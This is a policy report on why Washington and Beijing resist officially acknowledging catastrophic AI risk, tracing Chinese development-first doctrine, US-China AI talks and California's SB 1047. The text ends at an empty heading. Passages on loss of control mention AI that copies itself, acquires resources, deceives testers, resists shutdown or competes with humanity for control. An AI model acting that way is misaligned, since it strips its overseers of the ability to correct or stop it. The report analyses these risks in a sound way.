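# Why Washington and Beijing resist officially acknowledging catastrophic AI risk

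## What counts as officially acknowledging catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death or damage on a national or global scale. Many scientists think the risk is real, as do the heads of several companies that build frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time). Some of these executives have asked governments to act. The United States and Chinese governments matter most because their countries' companies build nearly all frontier AI, but both have been slow to say officially, alone or together, that the risk exists.

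In September 2026 the US and Chinese presidents sounded far apart on AI risk. On September 14 Donald Trump posted that AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, ABC News, 2026). Ten days later, at the White House, Xi Jinping spoke of a responsibility to keep AI's development "always under human control". *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) contrasted his remark with Trump's resistance to curbs.

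It is tempting to conclude that Beijing admits the danger and Washington denies it. That is too simple. Xi's remark left out what would happen if control failed. And late the next day the White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a regular dialogue with Beijing on "risks and benefits related to SI". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for advanced AI since that month. (Researchers use the word for something narrower, AI far beyond human ability.)

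In this report, an official acknowledgment is a statement by a head of state, government or ruling party, in its own name, that catastrophic AI risk is real. Warnings from companies do not qualify, however alarming. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over "the entire internet", he was speaking for Anthropic at most.

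### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means people using AI to do harm they could not otherwise have done. Weapons are the usual example. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding guidance document from 2025, describes how extremists or terrorists could use AI to learn to design, make and use nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. In its account, a model's training data includes basic theory about these weapons, and retrieval tools, which let the model look things up as it answers, fill in the gaps.

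Loss of control means that people can no longer oversee, correct or stop an AI system, whether or not anyone intended harm. The same drafters imagine an AI that makes a sudden leap in intelligence, acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control. Accidents can also be catastrophic, for instance if a faulty system brought down a national power grid, but the political argument has mostly been about misuse and loss of control.

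Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, found no established definition in the Chinese literature for *shikong*, or loss of control, as applied to AI. Li proposed one in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published by Tsinghua University's security studies center, CISS. Under this definition, a system is out of control if it fails to run as people intended or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. A chatbot that gives wrong answers meets the first condition, even though anyone can switch it off. This section counts only the second condition as loss of control.

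Li also borrows two tests that lawyers use in international law to decide whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" requires the state to organize, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, in addition to funding or equipping it. "Effective control" is stricter and requires direct orders behind particular acts. The difference between the tests is large when they are applied to AI systems, because a company might plan the work of ten thousand AI agents without anyone ordering, or even seeing, most of what they do. A government's promise of "human control" does not specify which kind of control it means.

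Chinese statements are easy to misread in translation. Li's glossary also uses *shikong* for the spread of weapons knowledge through AI, which is misuse, so an official who warns of *shikong* may be thinking of terrorists rather than a rogue machine. The related word *kekong*, "controllable", is even more ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

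### A scale of official statements

Official statements differ in how much they concede. From weakest to strongest:

1. A general call for safe or beneficial AI. On May 19, 2026 the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries should "promote the development and improve the governance of AI" for the good of civilization, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Nobody could object to this, and it concedes no danger.

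2. A promise of human control. In Shenzhen on November 19, 2026 Xi told Trump that both countries should prevent AI risks and make sure AI always stays under human control, according to the Russian-language account in Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). The promise implies that people could lose control, but listeners have to draw the implication themselves.

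3. Naming loss of control as a risk. Xi did this in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, in what Arcesati calls the first known mention by Xi of *shikong* as a risk specific to AI.

4. Saying that it could be catastrophic. The drafters of the 2025 framework call for strict prevention of uncontrolled risks "that could threaten the survival and development of humanity".

5. Accepting that action must follow. In the English text of the framework, developers "will be required to conduct regular testing" for potential loss of control. The Chinese sentence is softer. It has developers testing regularly and contains no word for "required".

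Action in the fifth sense might be a testing rule, a law, an emergency plan, or pacing, which means deliberately slowing or staging frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up.

On the scale of candor about loss of control, Trump's "hoax" posts fall below the bottom because they deny the risk outright. The White House line about "risks and benefits" is near the bottom because it grants that there are risks but names none. A government can be much franker about misuse. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of AI practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). That is a fairly plain admission that the models could be dangerous in the wrong hands, but it doesn't address whether humans could lose control of them.

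A government can act on a danger without its leader first acknowledging it. Trump boasted of having stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things while calling the larger fear a hoax. In the framework, by contrast, technical bodies working under China's internet regulator used the strongest language on the list, but under the definition above, their words fall short of an acknowledgment by Xi, the government as a whole or the party.

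### Alone, in parallel, or together

An acknowledgment is unilateral if one government makes it and joint if both agree to the same words. Most acknowledgments by Washington and Beijing that look joint are parallel, meaning that each government publishes its own version at about the same time.

The two governments published different accounts of their September 2026 summit. In the White House version, the two leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" and set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), refers to a "China-U.S. AI dialogue" and does not use the new name. Both versions announced a channel for reporting incidents, though *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House did not define an incident.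 The governments used different names for the technology within a day of supposedly agreeing on one, so they had not agreed on a text.

A signed text settles such questions in advance because negotiators on both sides approve every word, and either government can later hold the other to it. In 2023 both governments set a precedent on AI by joining more than two dozen others in the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions the potential for catastrophic harm. The United States joined under the previous administration.

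A readout is much weaker, because it is one government's published summary of a meeting and the other side has not agreed to it. It is good evidence of what the publishing government wants people to believe about its own position, but poor evidence about the other side. According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), Trump told Xi on September 24 that AI bears on the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. Trump may have said something like this, ten days after the "hoax" posts, but the sentence is a Chinese paraphrase without quotation marks and does not commit anyone in Washington to that view.

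A topic's absence from a readout is also hard to interpret. *Trump and Xi in Beijing* (AsiaNews, 2026) reports that the May 2026 summit ended with no joint statement, so outsiders had to compare each side's summary. The White House fact sheet mentioned rare earths, the metals that China dominates and American manufacturers need. China's main diplomatic readout did not, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. That omission doesn't show that the subject never came up, and the same caution applies when one side's summary leaves out AI safety.

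One official's spoken claim about what both leaders agreed is an even weaker form of acknowledgment. After that summit, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on AI, but Guo, for Beijing, confirmed only a "dialogue". In November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua reported that Xi made a more general request at the Shenzhen meeting, that AI always stay under human control. Bessent may well have been right about the conversation, but a Chinese official could still disown his claim without consequence.

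### Who speaks for each state

The US president outranks everyone else in the executive branch, but his statements carry different weight depending on their form. A social media post is evidence of what Trump thinks that day. A fact sheet is the White House's formal wording, so it is a better guide to what the government will stand behind. An executive order also directs the agencies, but only until a president revokes it. After returning to office in 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI oversight, and more than 16 months passed before he signed a fuller replacement.

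Cabinet members and senior advisers speak with authority on their own subjects, and sometimes narrow what the president has just agreed to. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Foreign governments should read the fact sheet in light of that statement.

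A federal statute saying that AI could cause a catastrophe would be the hardest American acknowledgment to undo. Laws are hard to pass, but they stay in force after the president who signs them leaves office. They also commit the country, while a senator's speech or a committee hearing commits only the people involved. State legislatures pass AI laws too, but they do not speak for the country, and Washington can block their laws through preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state ones.

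Fewer people in China disagree openly, and less of what they say is public. Xi's own words carry the most weight. Until July 2026, Arcesati notes, his richest remarks on AI came in study sessions of the Politburo, the party's top body of about two dozen officials, and outsiders saw only summaries. A full speech before a foreign audience therefore counts for more. Specialists also look at where a topic appears in a speech. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group observed that leaders used to mention safety at the end of their remarks on AI, or briefly among other topics, and that Xi gave it a prominent place in Shanghai.

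Below Xi, the Foreign Ministry mostly repeats settled formulas to foreigners, so its statements reflect the existing line and are unlikely to reveal a new one. The internet regulator and the planning commission matter more for companies because they turn the line into rules. An essay in the party's main theory journal has the party's approval but doesn't commit Xi to every sentence, so the leadership can use it to prepare or explain a position. The journal ran an essay on AI the day before the Shanghai speech. Arcesati read it as a sign that the party was moving toward a broad idea of human control that includes preserving human judgment and power.

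State media publish both official readouts and commentaries. The readouts, published by the state news agency Xinhua, have the standing of the government itself, while commentaries carry less authority. When People's Daily, the party's newspaper, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with America, Tian (2026), in *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*, treated it as one of Beijing's clearest statements on the matter. The commentary was a notable signal, but it did not have the standing of an official readout. Scholars such as Li do not speak for the state, even at the best-connected universities.

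Official statements don't settle what anyone privately believes. Arcesati doubts that Xi's words show a worry about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Lu leaves open whether the new tone is strategic or opportunistic. An insincere acknowledgment can still matter, because other governments, companies and citizens can quote it back to the government that made it.

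### The four objections

American opponents of acknowledgment say it would give the government grounds to regulate AI, since a government that calls a technology potentially catastrophic will struggle to justify leaving it alone. They also say America would lose the AI race because the resulting rules would slow American companies but not Chinese ones.

Acknowledging catastrophic AI risk conflicts with Beijing's development-first policy, which holds that economic and technological development is the basis of security and that safety rules must not slow it. Chinese officials also fear that acknowledgment would invite foreign pressure in the name of safety, which they call containment. They accuse the United States of using security arguments to hold back China's rise, and they cite American export controls on advanced chips, chipmaking tools and AI models.

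## 2017–2024: Beijing's development-first policy and the first talks

China's government stated its development-first policy in one sentence of a national security white paper issued on May 12, 2025. The key clause is "lack of development is the greatest insecurity", in the rough English translation posted by Erickson (2025) in *New White Paper*. Matt Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, had already described this as a long-standing party phrase that Chinese scholars and policy advisers often invoke when they discuss AI.

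The Chinese word behind "insecurity" is *anquan*, which means both safety and security and is also used in the Chinese term for AI safety. Read literally, the slogan means that falling behind is the worst safety failure.

### Why stagnation counts as a danger

The Chinese Communist Party faces no competitive elections, so its claim to govern rests on what it delivers, above all rising living standards. *Shooting the Suns*, a 2026 essay on China and AI in The Ideas Letter, calls economic development the party's "ultimate social pacifier". The Chinese economy grew roughly a hundredfold between the late 1970s and the early 2020s, and many citizens can judge the party's record by their own housing and healthcare. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* refers to an "implicit social contract" between the party and the people. On this view, a long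 slump would threaten the party's hold on power as well as the economy.

The party also argues from history that weakness invites foreign coercion. European powers and then Japan preyed on a weak China in the nineteenth century, and the reformer Kang Youwei concluded that material power determined a nation's strength. The 1991 Gulf War reinforced the lesson, after which Chinese military planners judged their forces to be decades behind America's. In 2006 the State Council, China's cabinet, warned that in areas vital to national security "real core technologies cannot be bought", a line the Center for Strategic Translation treats as typical of the period's planning documents. The 2025 white paper still listed technologies "controlled by others" among China's risks.

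If growth keeps the party in power and national strength keeps foreigners from dictating terms to China, stagnation endangers both the party's rule and the country's independence. Any rule that slows an important technology therefore does some harm to security. According to the white paper, when development stalls, security becomes hard to achieve and its foundations weaken.

The argument is serious, but it shows only that stagnation is dangerous, not that it is the "greatest" danger. It doesn't compare stagnation with a disaster caused by the technology itself, which could wreck the economy and the state together. The white paper partly concedes this when it goes on to call security the premise of development. Xi also put security first in November 2013, when he told the party that reform and development could advance only if the country was secure and society stable, according to a collection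 of his statements compiled at Lanzhou University.

The doctrine does not forbid safety rules. In October 2020 the party made "coordinating development and security" part of the guiding thought for its next five-year plan, which Jie Dalei of Peking University identifies as a turning point. Jie also says the relationship between the two goals is very challenging to manage. In practice, officials who propose a new rule have to show that it won't hold China back, while opponents can cite the party's slogan.

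### From the 2017 plan to the generative AI rules

In 2017, the State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China a global leader in AI by 2030. A 2025 history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes the next few years as a time of heavy investment and minimal regulation. Cities and provinces competed to become AI hubs. Chinese startups' share of global AI equity funding rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, ahead of the American share of 38 percent.

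*A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* (2024), by Graham Webster and Ryan Hass of Brookings, describes the plan as an effort to foster development while avoiding risks to social, economic and political stability. At the time, Chinese leaders knew AI mostly as face recognition, speech recognition and factory automation. These uses gave them little reason to fear that AI would escape human control, so the plan's light touch is weak evidence of how they viewed catastrophic risk.

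Chinese regulators became stricter from 2020. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, the economy grew 8.4 percent in 2021, and many in the party believed that China had largely caught up with America. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, wrote binding rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, including a duty to "actively transmit positive energy". According to the Carnegie account, this was part of a cycle in which Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it to get growth when they feel vulnerable. Despite the development-first policy, party leaders have been quite willing to burden companies to control information, but until about 2023 they had no comparable commitment to preventing AI catastrophes.

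When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese officials learned that their companies were behind. This came at a bad time for them. Washington had restricted sales of advanced chips to China the month before, and crowds were protesting pandemic lockdowns. The economy grew 3.1 percent that year, according to Carnegie. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent by June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure.

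The CAC nevertheless began with its old habits. In April 2023 it released draft rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) that required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs. No developer could have met that standard. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, and Baidu, which had just launched a chatbot, lobbied quietly. Sheehan, interviewed in Colville's *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024), adds that other parts of the bureaucracy, concerned about the economy and competition with America, objected to sacrificing the AI industry to censorship.

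The final version came out on July 13. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the main changes:

- The rules no longer covered research and development, or services not offered to the public.
- Companies no longer had three months to retrain a model after learning that it produced banned content. They could use other ways of filtering.
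- The duty to "prevent fake information" became a duty to be more transparent and reduce harmful fake information.

The planning commission, whose main business is economic growth, signed the new rules second, after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. Signing order reflects influence in the Chinese system. Lawyers at the firm Zhong Lun compared the draft and final texts and found that the final version was more restrained in the duties it placed on companies and stronger in its encouragement of industry. The next day, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan published a guide to the rules with the party's slogan about development and insecurity in its title.

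The loosening of the generative AI rules is the clearest case of Beijing's development-first policy at work, but it is easy to overstate. Regulators mostly relaxed censorship, and by less than the text suggests. Sheehan spoke to Chinese entrepreneurs in Shanghai in mid-2024 and found that the CAC was still constantly testing their models and changing its mind from week to week about what content was unacceptable. Angela Zhang (2024) argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the generative AI rules and similar measures did more to enable the industry than to protect the public.

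The exemption for research matters most for catastrophic risk, because a company could train a very capable model and run it internally without coming under these rules. The exemption makes sense if the concern is what the public might read, but a system that people cannot stop may become dangerous in the laboratory, before any user has seen it.

### Human control becomes an official phrase

Chinese scientists were discussing catastrophic AI risk well before the government did. In 2021 Gao Wen, the head of a major AI laboratory who had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Gao and his co-authors warned that, without enough countermeasures, a system that improved itself until it far surpassed human thinking would by default lead to catastrophe. In October 2023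 Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, signed a paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that listed human extinction among the possible results of unchecked AI.

Officials adopted a small part of this vocabulary. In 2021, an expert committee of the science ministry had written that AI should always be under human control. On May 30, 2023, Xi chaired a party meeting that warned of AI's risks and called for stronger national security measures. The Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023) noted the tension between this warning and Beijing's determination to lead in advanced technology.

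In October 2023 Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles for other governments. It made the committee's phrase about human control a position of the top leadership. The initiative opens by calling AI governance a matter that bears on the fate of all humanity, and it refers to risks that are hard to foresee. It asks countries to give equal weight to development and security, which is a concession to safety compared with the slogan. But it names no catastrophe and puts no limit on what anyone may build. Much of the text concerns sovereignty, including a demand that countries not use superior AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in other states' affairs.

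A few weeks later, China sent a vice minister who had been an AI researcher to Britain's AI Safety Summit and signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration's mention of catastrophic harm went further than anything in Xi's initiative. Sheehan cautions that the signature doesn't prove China shared this concern, since Chinese officials had often said they feared being excluded from making international rules and so had good reason to sign either way.

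The July 2024 decision of the Third Plenum is better evidence, because party leaders addressed it to their own bureaucracy. A Third Plenum is a meeting, held about every five years, where the party's senior leadership sets economic and social policy. The official English version of the decision calls on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal translation is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." Because *anquan* is ambiguous, Sheehan looked at the clause's placement. It appears in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and biosecurity and near the prevention of natural disasters, while the party discusses AI-generated content elsewhere in the document. This suggests that the leadership had begun to group AI with things that can kill many people.

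Later explanations made the party's position less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while a follow-up article in People's Daily called for research into "frontier safety technology" and controllable large models. Months later, there was still no clear sign of a government-linked institution to do the work. By the end of 2024, the party had asked for oversight of AI safety without saying which dangers it meant.

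### Why catastrophic risk was hard to say

A government that acknowledges catastrophic AI risk comes under pressure to limit frontier models, and in 2023 and 2024 the leading ones were American. If the United States and China stopped developing them at the same time, the United States would keep its lead. A government that regards falling behind as the greatest threat to its security would see little benefit in that arrangement, and would wonder why the leading country was proposing it.

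Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials reasoned this way. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), he said they "naturally view" any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". Their suspicion had some basis, since Sullivan had said that America should keep as large a lead as possible, and the Biden administration had restricted chip sales to that end. In later years, Beijing's complaint about those restrictions grew into a larger argument about containment.

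According to Sullivan, a second obstacle was that Chinese officials regarded American talk of misalignment and loss of control as "a bit abstract" and not very relevant to the way AI was spreading in China. In the same article, Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, attributes this to different goals, with American companies pursuing AGI while Beijing wanted AI in factories, robots and household devices. From Beijing's perspective, loss of control could look like a problem that Americans were creating for themselves.

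Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, doubts this. He says Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and leaders of top Chinese laboratories have complained openly about how little computing power they have. He thinks they were behind because they lacked the means to keep up, and that Beijing presented this as a virtue. The Los Angeles Times cautioned that new talks could follow a familiar pattern in US–China diplomacy, in which Beijing wins concessions by claiming to be behind.

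Kennedy's and Remler's accounts can be reconciled. Officials in the foreign and planning ministries could sincerely think of AI in terms of applications while engineers in Beijing and Hangzhou wanted to match OpenAI. Ignorance of the risk is a weak explanation for the government's silence, because Gao had warned of catastrophe in print and Yao had direct access to officials. In March 2024, senior Chinese and Western scientists also met in Beijing and agreed on red lines that frontier AI should not cross. Two months later, the Chinese startup Zhipu signed international safety commitments in Seoul.

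Being behind in AI may not be enough to explain Beijing's silence about catastrophic risk. A trailing country might be expected to talk more about catastrophe, since a frightened world could restrain the leader. Beijing could have accused American companies of racing toward something nobody could control. It made little of that accusation, probably because it could not make Washington keep to a limit, whereas Washington already controlled chips that China needed. Chinese officials were also urging their own companies to catch up, and warning that the goal might be lethal would have undercut that effort.

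The social contract behind the doctrine also directed attention to jobs rather than catastrophic AI risk. The Strategist cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI and related technologies could displace about 26 percent of existing Chinese jobs over two decades. The party already understood how mass unemployment would threaten it, but it had no experience with machines that resisted shutdown.

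### Woodside, Geneva and Peru

Biden and Xi agreed to begin official talks on AI when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. Their governments described the agreement differently. According to the White House readout, the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety. Xinhua reported only that they would set up a governmental dialogue on AI. Webster and Hass pointed out the difference in January 2024 and warned that the parties hadn't agreed on what problem they were meeting to solve. They noted that "AI" in such talks could mean anything from self-driving cars to a robot apocalypse.

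They also predicted that the dialogue would get stuck if Chinese officials used the meetings to contest chip controls or Americans used them to condemn China's domestic surveillance. They advised looking for early wins, such as a common understanding that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons. Sheehan suggested something similar in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024), arguing that a nuclear pledge would be symbolically meaningful and require little of either government.

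The Japan Times (2024) reported that American and Chinese officials, roughly nine on each side, met for seven hours in Geneva on May 14, 2024, and that both sides stressed their wish to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer. The White House said afterward that the Americans had emphasized the importance of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, as quoted in IT Brew's *The US, China, and the great AI race* (2024). A China specialist at Carnegie told Semafor that Beijing's aim was to strengthen its reputation as "a responsible power" in global governance, so safety was not necessarily why it attended.

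Private accounts of the talks were bleaker. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic, almost theoretical, and quickly turned to export controls. Part of the problem was that, according to Carnegie, the United States had brought some of its most technical people to discuss AI safety, while China's foreign ministry had sent a team whose strength was diplomacy. Diplomats gain little from debating whether a future model might deceive its testers and much more from raising a grievance their leaders care about. The approaching American election can't have helped either, since any commitment might have lasted only months.

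In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) concedes that the Geneva talks produced no significant results but says the two sides identified critical areas of risk for further work. He believes that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, sincerely thought AI risk required some cooperation, though with much less urgency than the Americans and on a longer timetable. Sullivan helped design this diplomacy and has been arguing for its revival, so he has reasons to present it as a promising start. His description of Chinese distrust is more credible, because it makes the diplomacy he wants to revive look harder.

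The one agreement came in Peru in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It had taken more than a year to negotiate, although hardly anyone would argue against it. Sullivan says it took so long because Chinese officials are "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing would visibly distance Beijing from Moscow.

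The quoted sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is narrower than some summaries, such as the Los Angeles Times report that both sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The sentence would still allow AI in systems that detect a launch or advise a commander, where a false alarm could lead a human to make the wrong decision.

The pledge also shows what Beijing could accept at the time. It required nothing of Chinese AI companies and set no limit on frontier models. It concerned a danger that both militaries had understood for decades, and neither leader had to say that an AI system might escape control. Among official statements, it counts as a promise of human control, limited to a single decision.

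Sullivan says he told the incoming Trump team that they should take up the dialogue. He says they had a "far more laissez-faire" view of AI and did not seem very interested. In a September 2026 column carried by Jewish World Review, Catherine Thorbecke wrote that the two governments had gone two years without official engagement on AI safety.

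## 2024–2025: Washington's fear of justifying regulation

The Trump officials who succeeded Sullivan's team had a domestic reason to say little about AI catastrophe. They feared that an official warning would lead to damaging regulation.

They fear that if the federal government officially says AI could kill many people, agencies, state legislators, courts and voters will ask why such a dangerous product has no rules of its own. Politicians would have no good answer, so they would write them. Small companies couldn't afford the lawyers, testers and auditors needed to comply, as large ones could, so the rules would keep the market leaders ahead and slow the whole industry. They therefore think it is safest for the government never to make that first statement.

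### From a warning to a rule

Biden's executive order of October 2023 shows how acknowledging AI's dangers can lead to regulation. It directed agencies across the government to work on those dangers and required companies to report safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (steps of arithmetic). California legislators used the same threshold in a 2024 bill. Trump later revoked the order, but California and New York both put the threshold into law in 2025.

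Supporters of state rules also quoted earlier admissions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of the 2024 bill with a letter in which current and former OpenAI employees pointed out that AI companies and "governments across the world" had already acknowledged the risks. A plaintiff could quote such admissions in court. Negligence cases depend partly on whether a harm was foreseeable, and a company would struggle to call a disaster unforeseeable if the White House had predicted it.

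It is less certain that public questions lead to actual rules. Acknowledging the risk probably makes regulation more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The Biden administration signed the Bletchley Declaration, but Congress passed no law binding the companies that build frontier AI. In a 2024 statement from his office, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the California bill, complained of "Congress's continuing paralysis" on technology.

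### Capture and censorship

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. Safety rules are vulnerable to this because much of the cost of complying is the same for large and small companies. A $5 million audit would be a negligible expense for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but it could bankrupt a startup with $10 million. A market leader that expects to pass any safety test can therefore gain by calling for one.

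Vice President JD Vance put this suspicion to world leaders in Paris in February 2025. In a clip published as TIME's *JD Vance Rails Against ‘Excessive’ AI Regulation at Paris Summit*, he said that the most aggressive demands for regulation often come from "people who already have an incumbent advantage in the market". He said that when such a company asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whom the rules would benefit. From the New World's *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally*, an essay praising the speech, went further and accused top AI companies of collusion in spreading a "Doomsayer" narrative.

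David Sacks, the venture capitalist and podcaster who became Trump's AI adviser, has been the most prominent advocate of this view inside the administration. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for a rush of state bills. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Sacks has also described AI alarm as the product of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. In September 2026 he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to growing competition from open-source AI models, which anyone can download and run.

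Sacks is right that the network exists. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces much of it to Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risk and now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation funded think tanks that influenced Biden's AI policy, as well as a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It has close links with Anthropic and is Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses in the article.

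But the opposing camp is at least as well organized. Transformer reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against the 2024 California bill, and that in 2025 the firm and an OpenAI co-founder launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million for industry-friendly candidates. Sacks himself has invested in Meta, Amazon and xAI. If funding discredits the people who warn about AI, it also discredits those who offer reassurance, and it doesn't settle whether the danger is real. On that question the administration's advisers relied on a technical judgment. In 2025 Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", a claim that has since become harder to defend.

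The fear of censorship arises because "safety" is such a broad word. Developers use much the same training methods to stop a model from explaining how to make nerve gas as they do to stop it from producing insults or unpopular opinions. A regulator with the power to call a model unsafe could use that power on political speech. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Paris speech, reports that Vance accused governments, businesses and nonprofits of advancing "ahistorical social agendas through AI". According to Deseret News (2025), he also called content moderation "authoritarian censorship". He could point to the European Union, where the Digital Services Act obliges large platforms to police what users post.

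China's 2023 draft rules, which would have required "truth" in all training data, are a better example than Europe's. So the worry is reasonable for a broad law that leaves "safety" undefined, but much less so for laws that apply only to mass casualties, such as the state laws described below.

### SB 1047

Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, was the first serious American attempt to regulate AI on grounds of catastrophe. It passed the state senate 32 to 1. The full text is in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, along with expensive modifications of such models. Their developers would have had to:

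- protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down fully, before starting to train it;
- write, follow and publish a safety protocol, with sensitive parts removed;
- assess before release whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", and keep it off the market if the risk was unreasonable;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with limited human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them.

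Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, backed California's SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill premature, and Andreessen Horowitz warned on its website that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

The most careful objections came from Democrats. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two members of Congress from Silicon Valley, wrote to the speaker of the state assembly that the bill would hold companies to tests and standards that were still "significantly underdeveloped". They thought that controlling the physical tools for making weapons would do more good than controlling software. They also expected developers to stop sharing their models openly, which would hurt the small companies that build on them. Like Republicans, they warned of regulatory capture,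 writing that a law covering only a few large firms creates a "real danger that these firms can influence regulatory processes". Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", as reported in Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024).

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener and said that other AI labs did too, which counts against the theory that the bill was a scheme by the market leaders. Anthropic, by contrast, said after late amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A proponent of the capture theory could answer that OpenAI wanted federal rules instead, which a large company might find easier to influence. But a theory that explains both a company's support for a rule and its opposition is almost impossible to test.

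OpenAI's letter also complicates the idea that acknowledging the risk helps justify regulation. It cited the Bletchley Declaration and Biden's executive order to argue that California should stand aside because Washington was already dealing with the problem. OpenAI was thus using federal acknowledgment as an argument against state regulation. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

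Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, while acknowledging the risk of an AI catastrophe. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic uses. Yet he wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve.

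### Washington stops talking about safety

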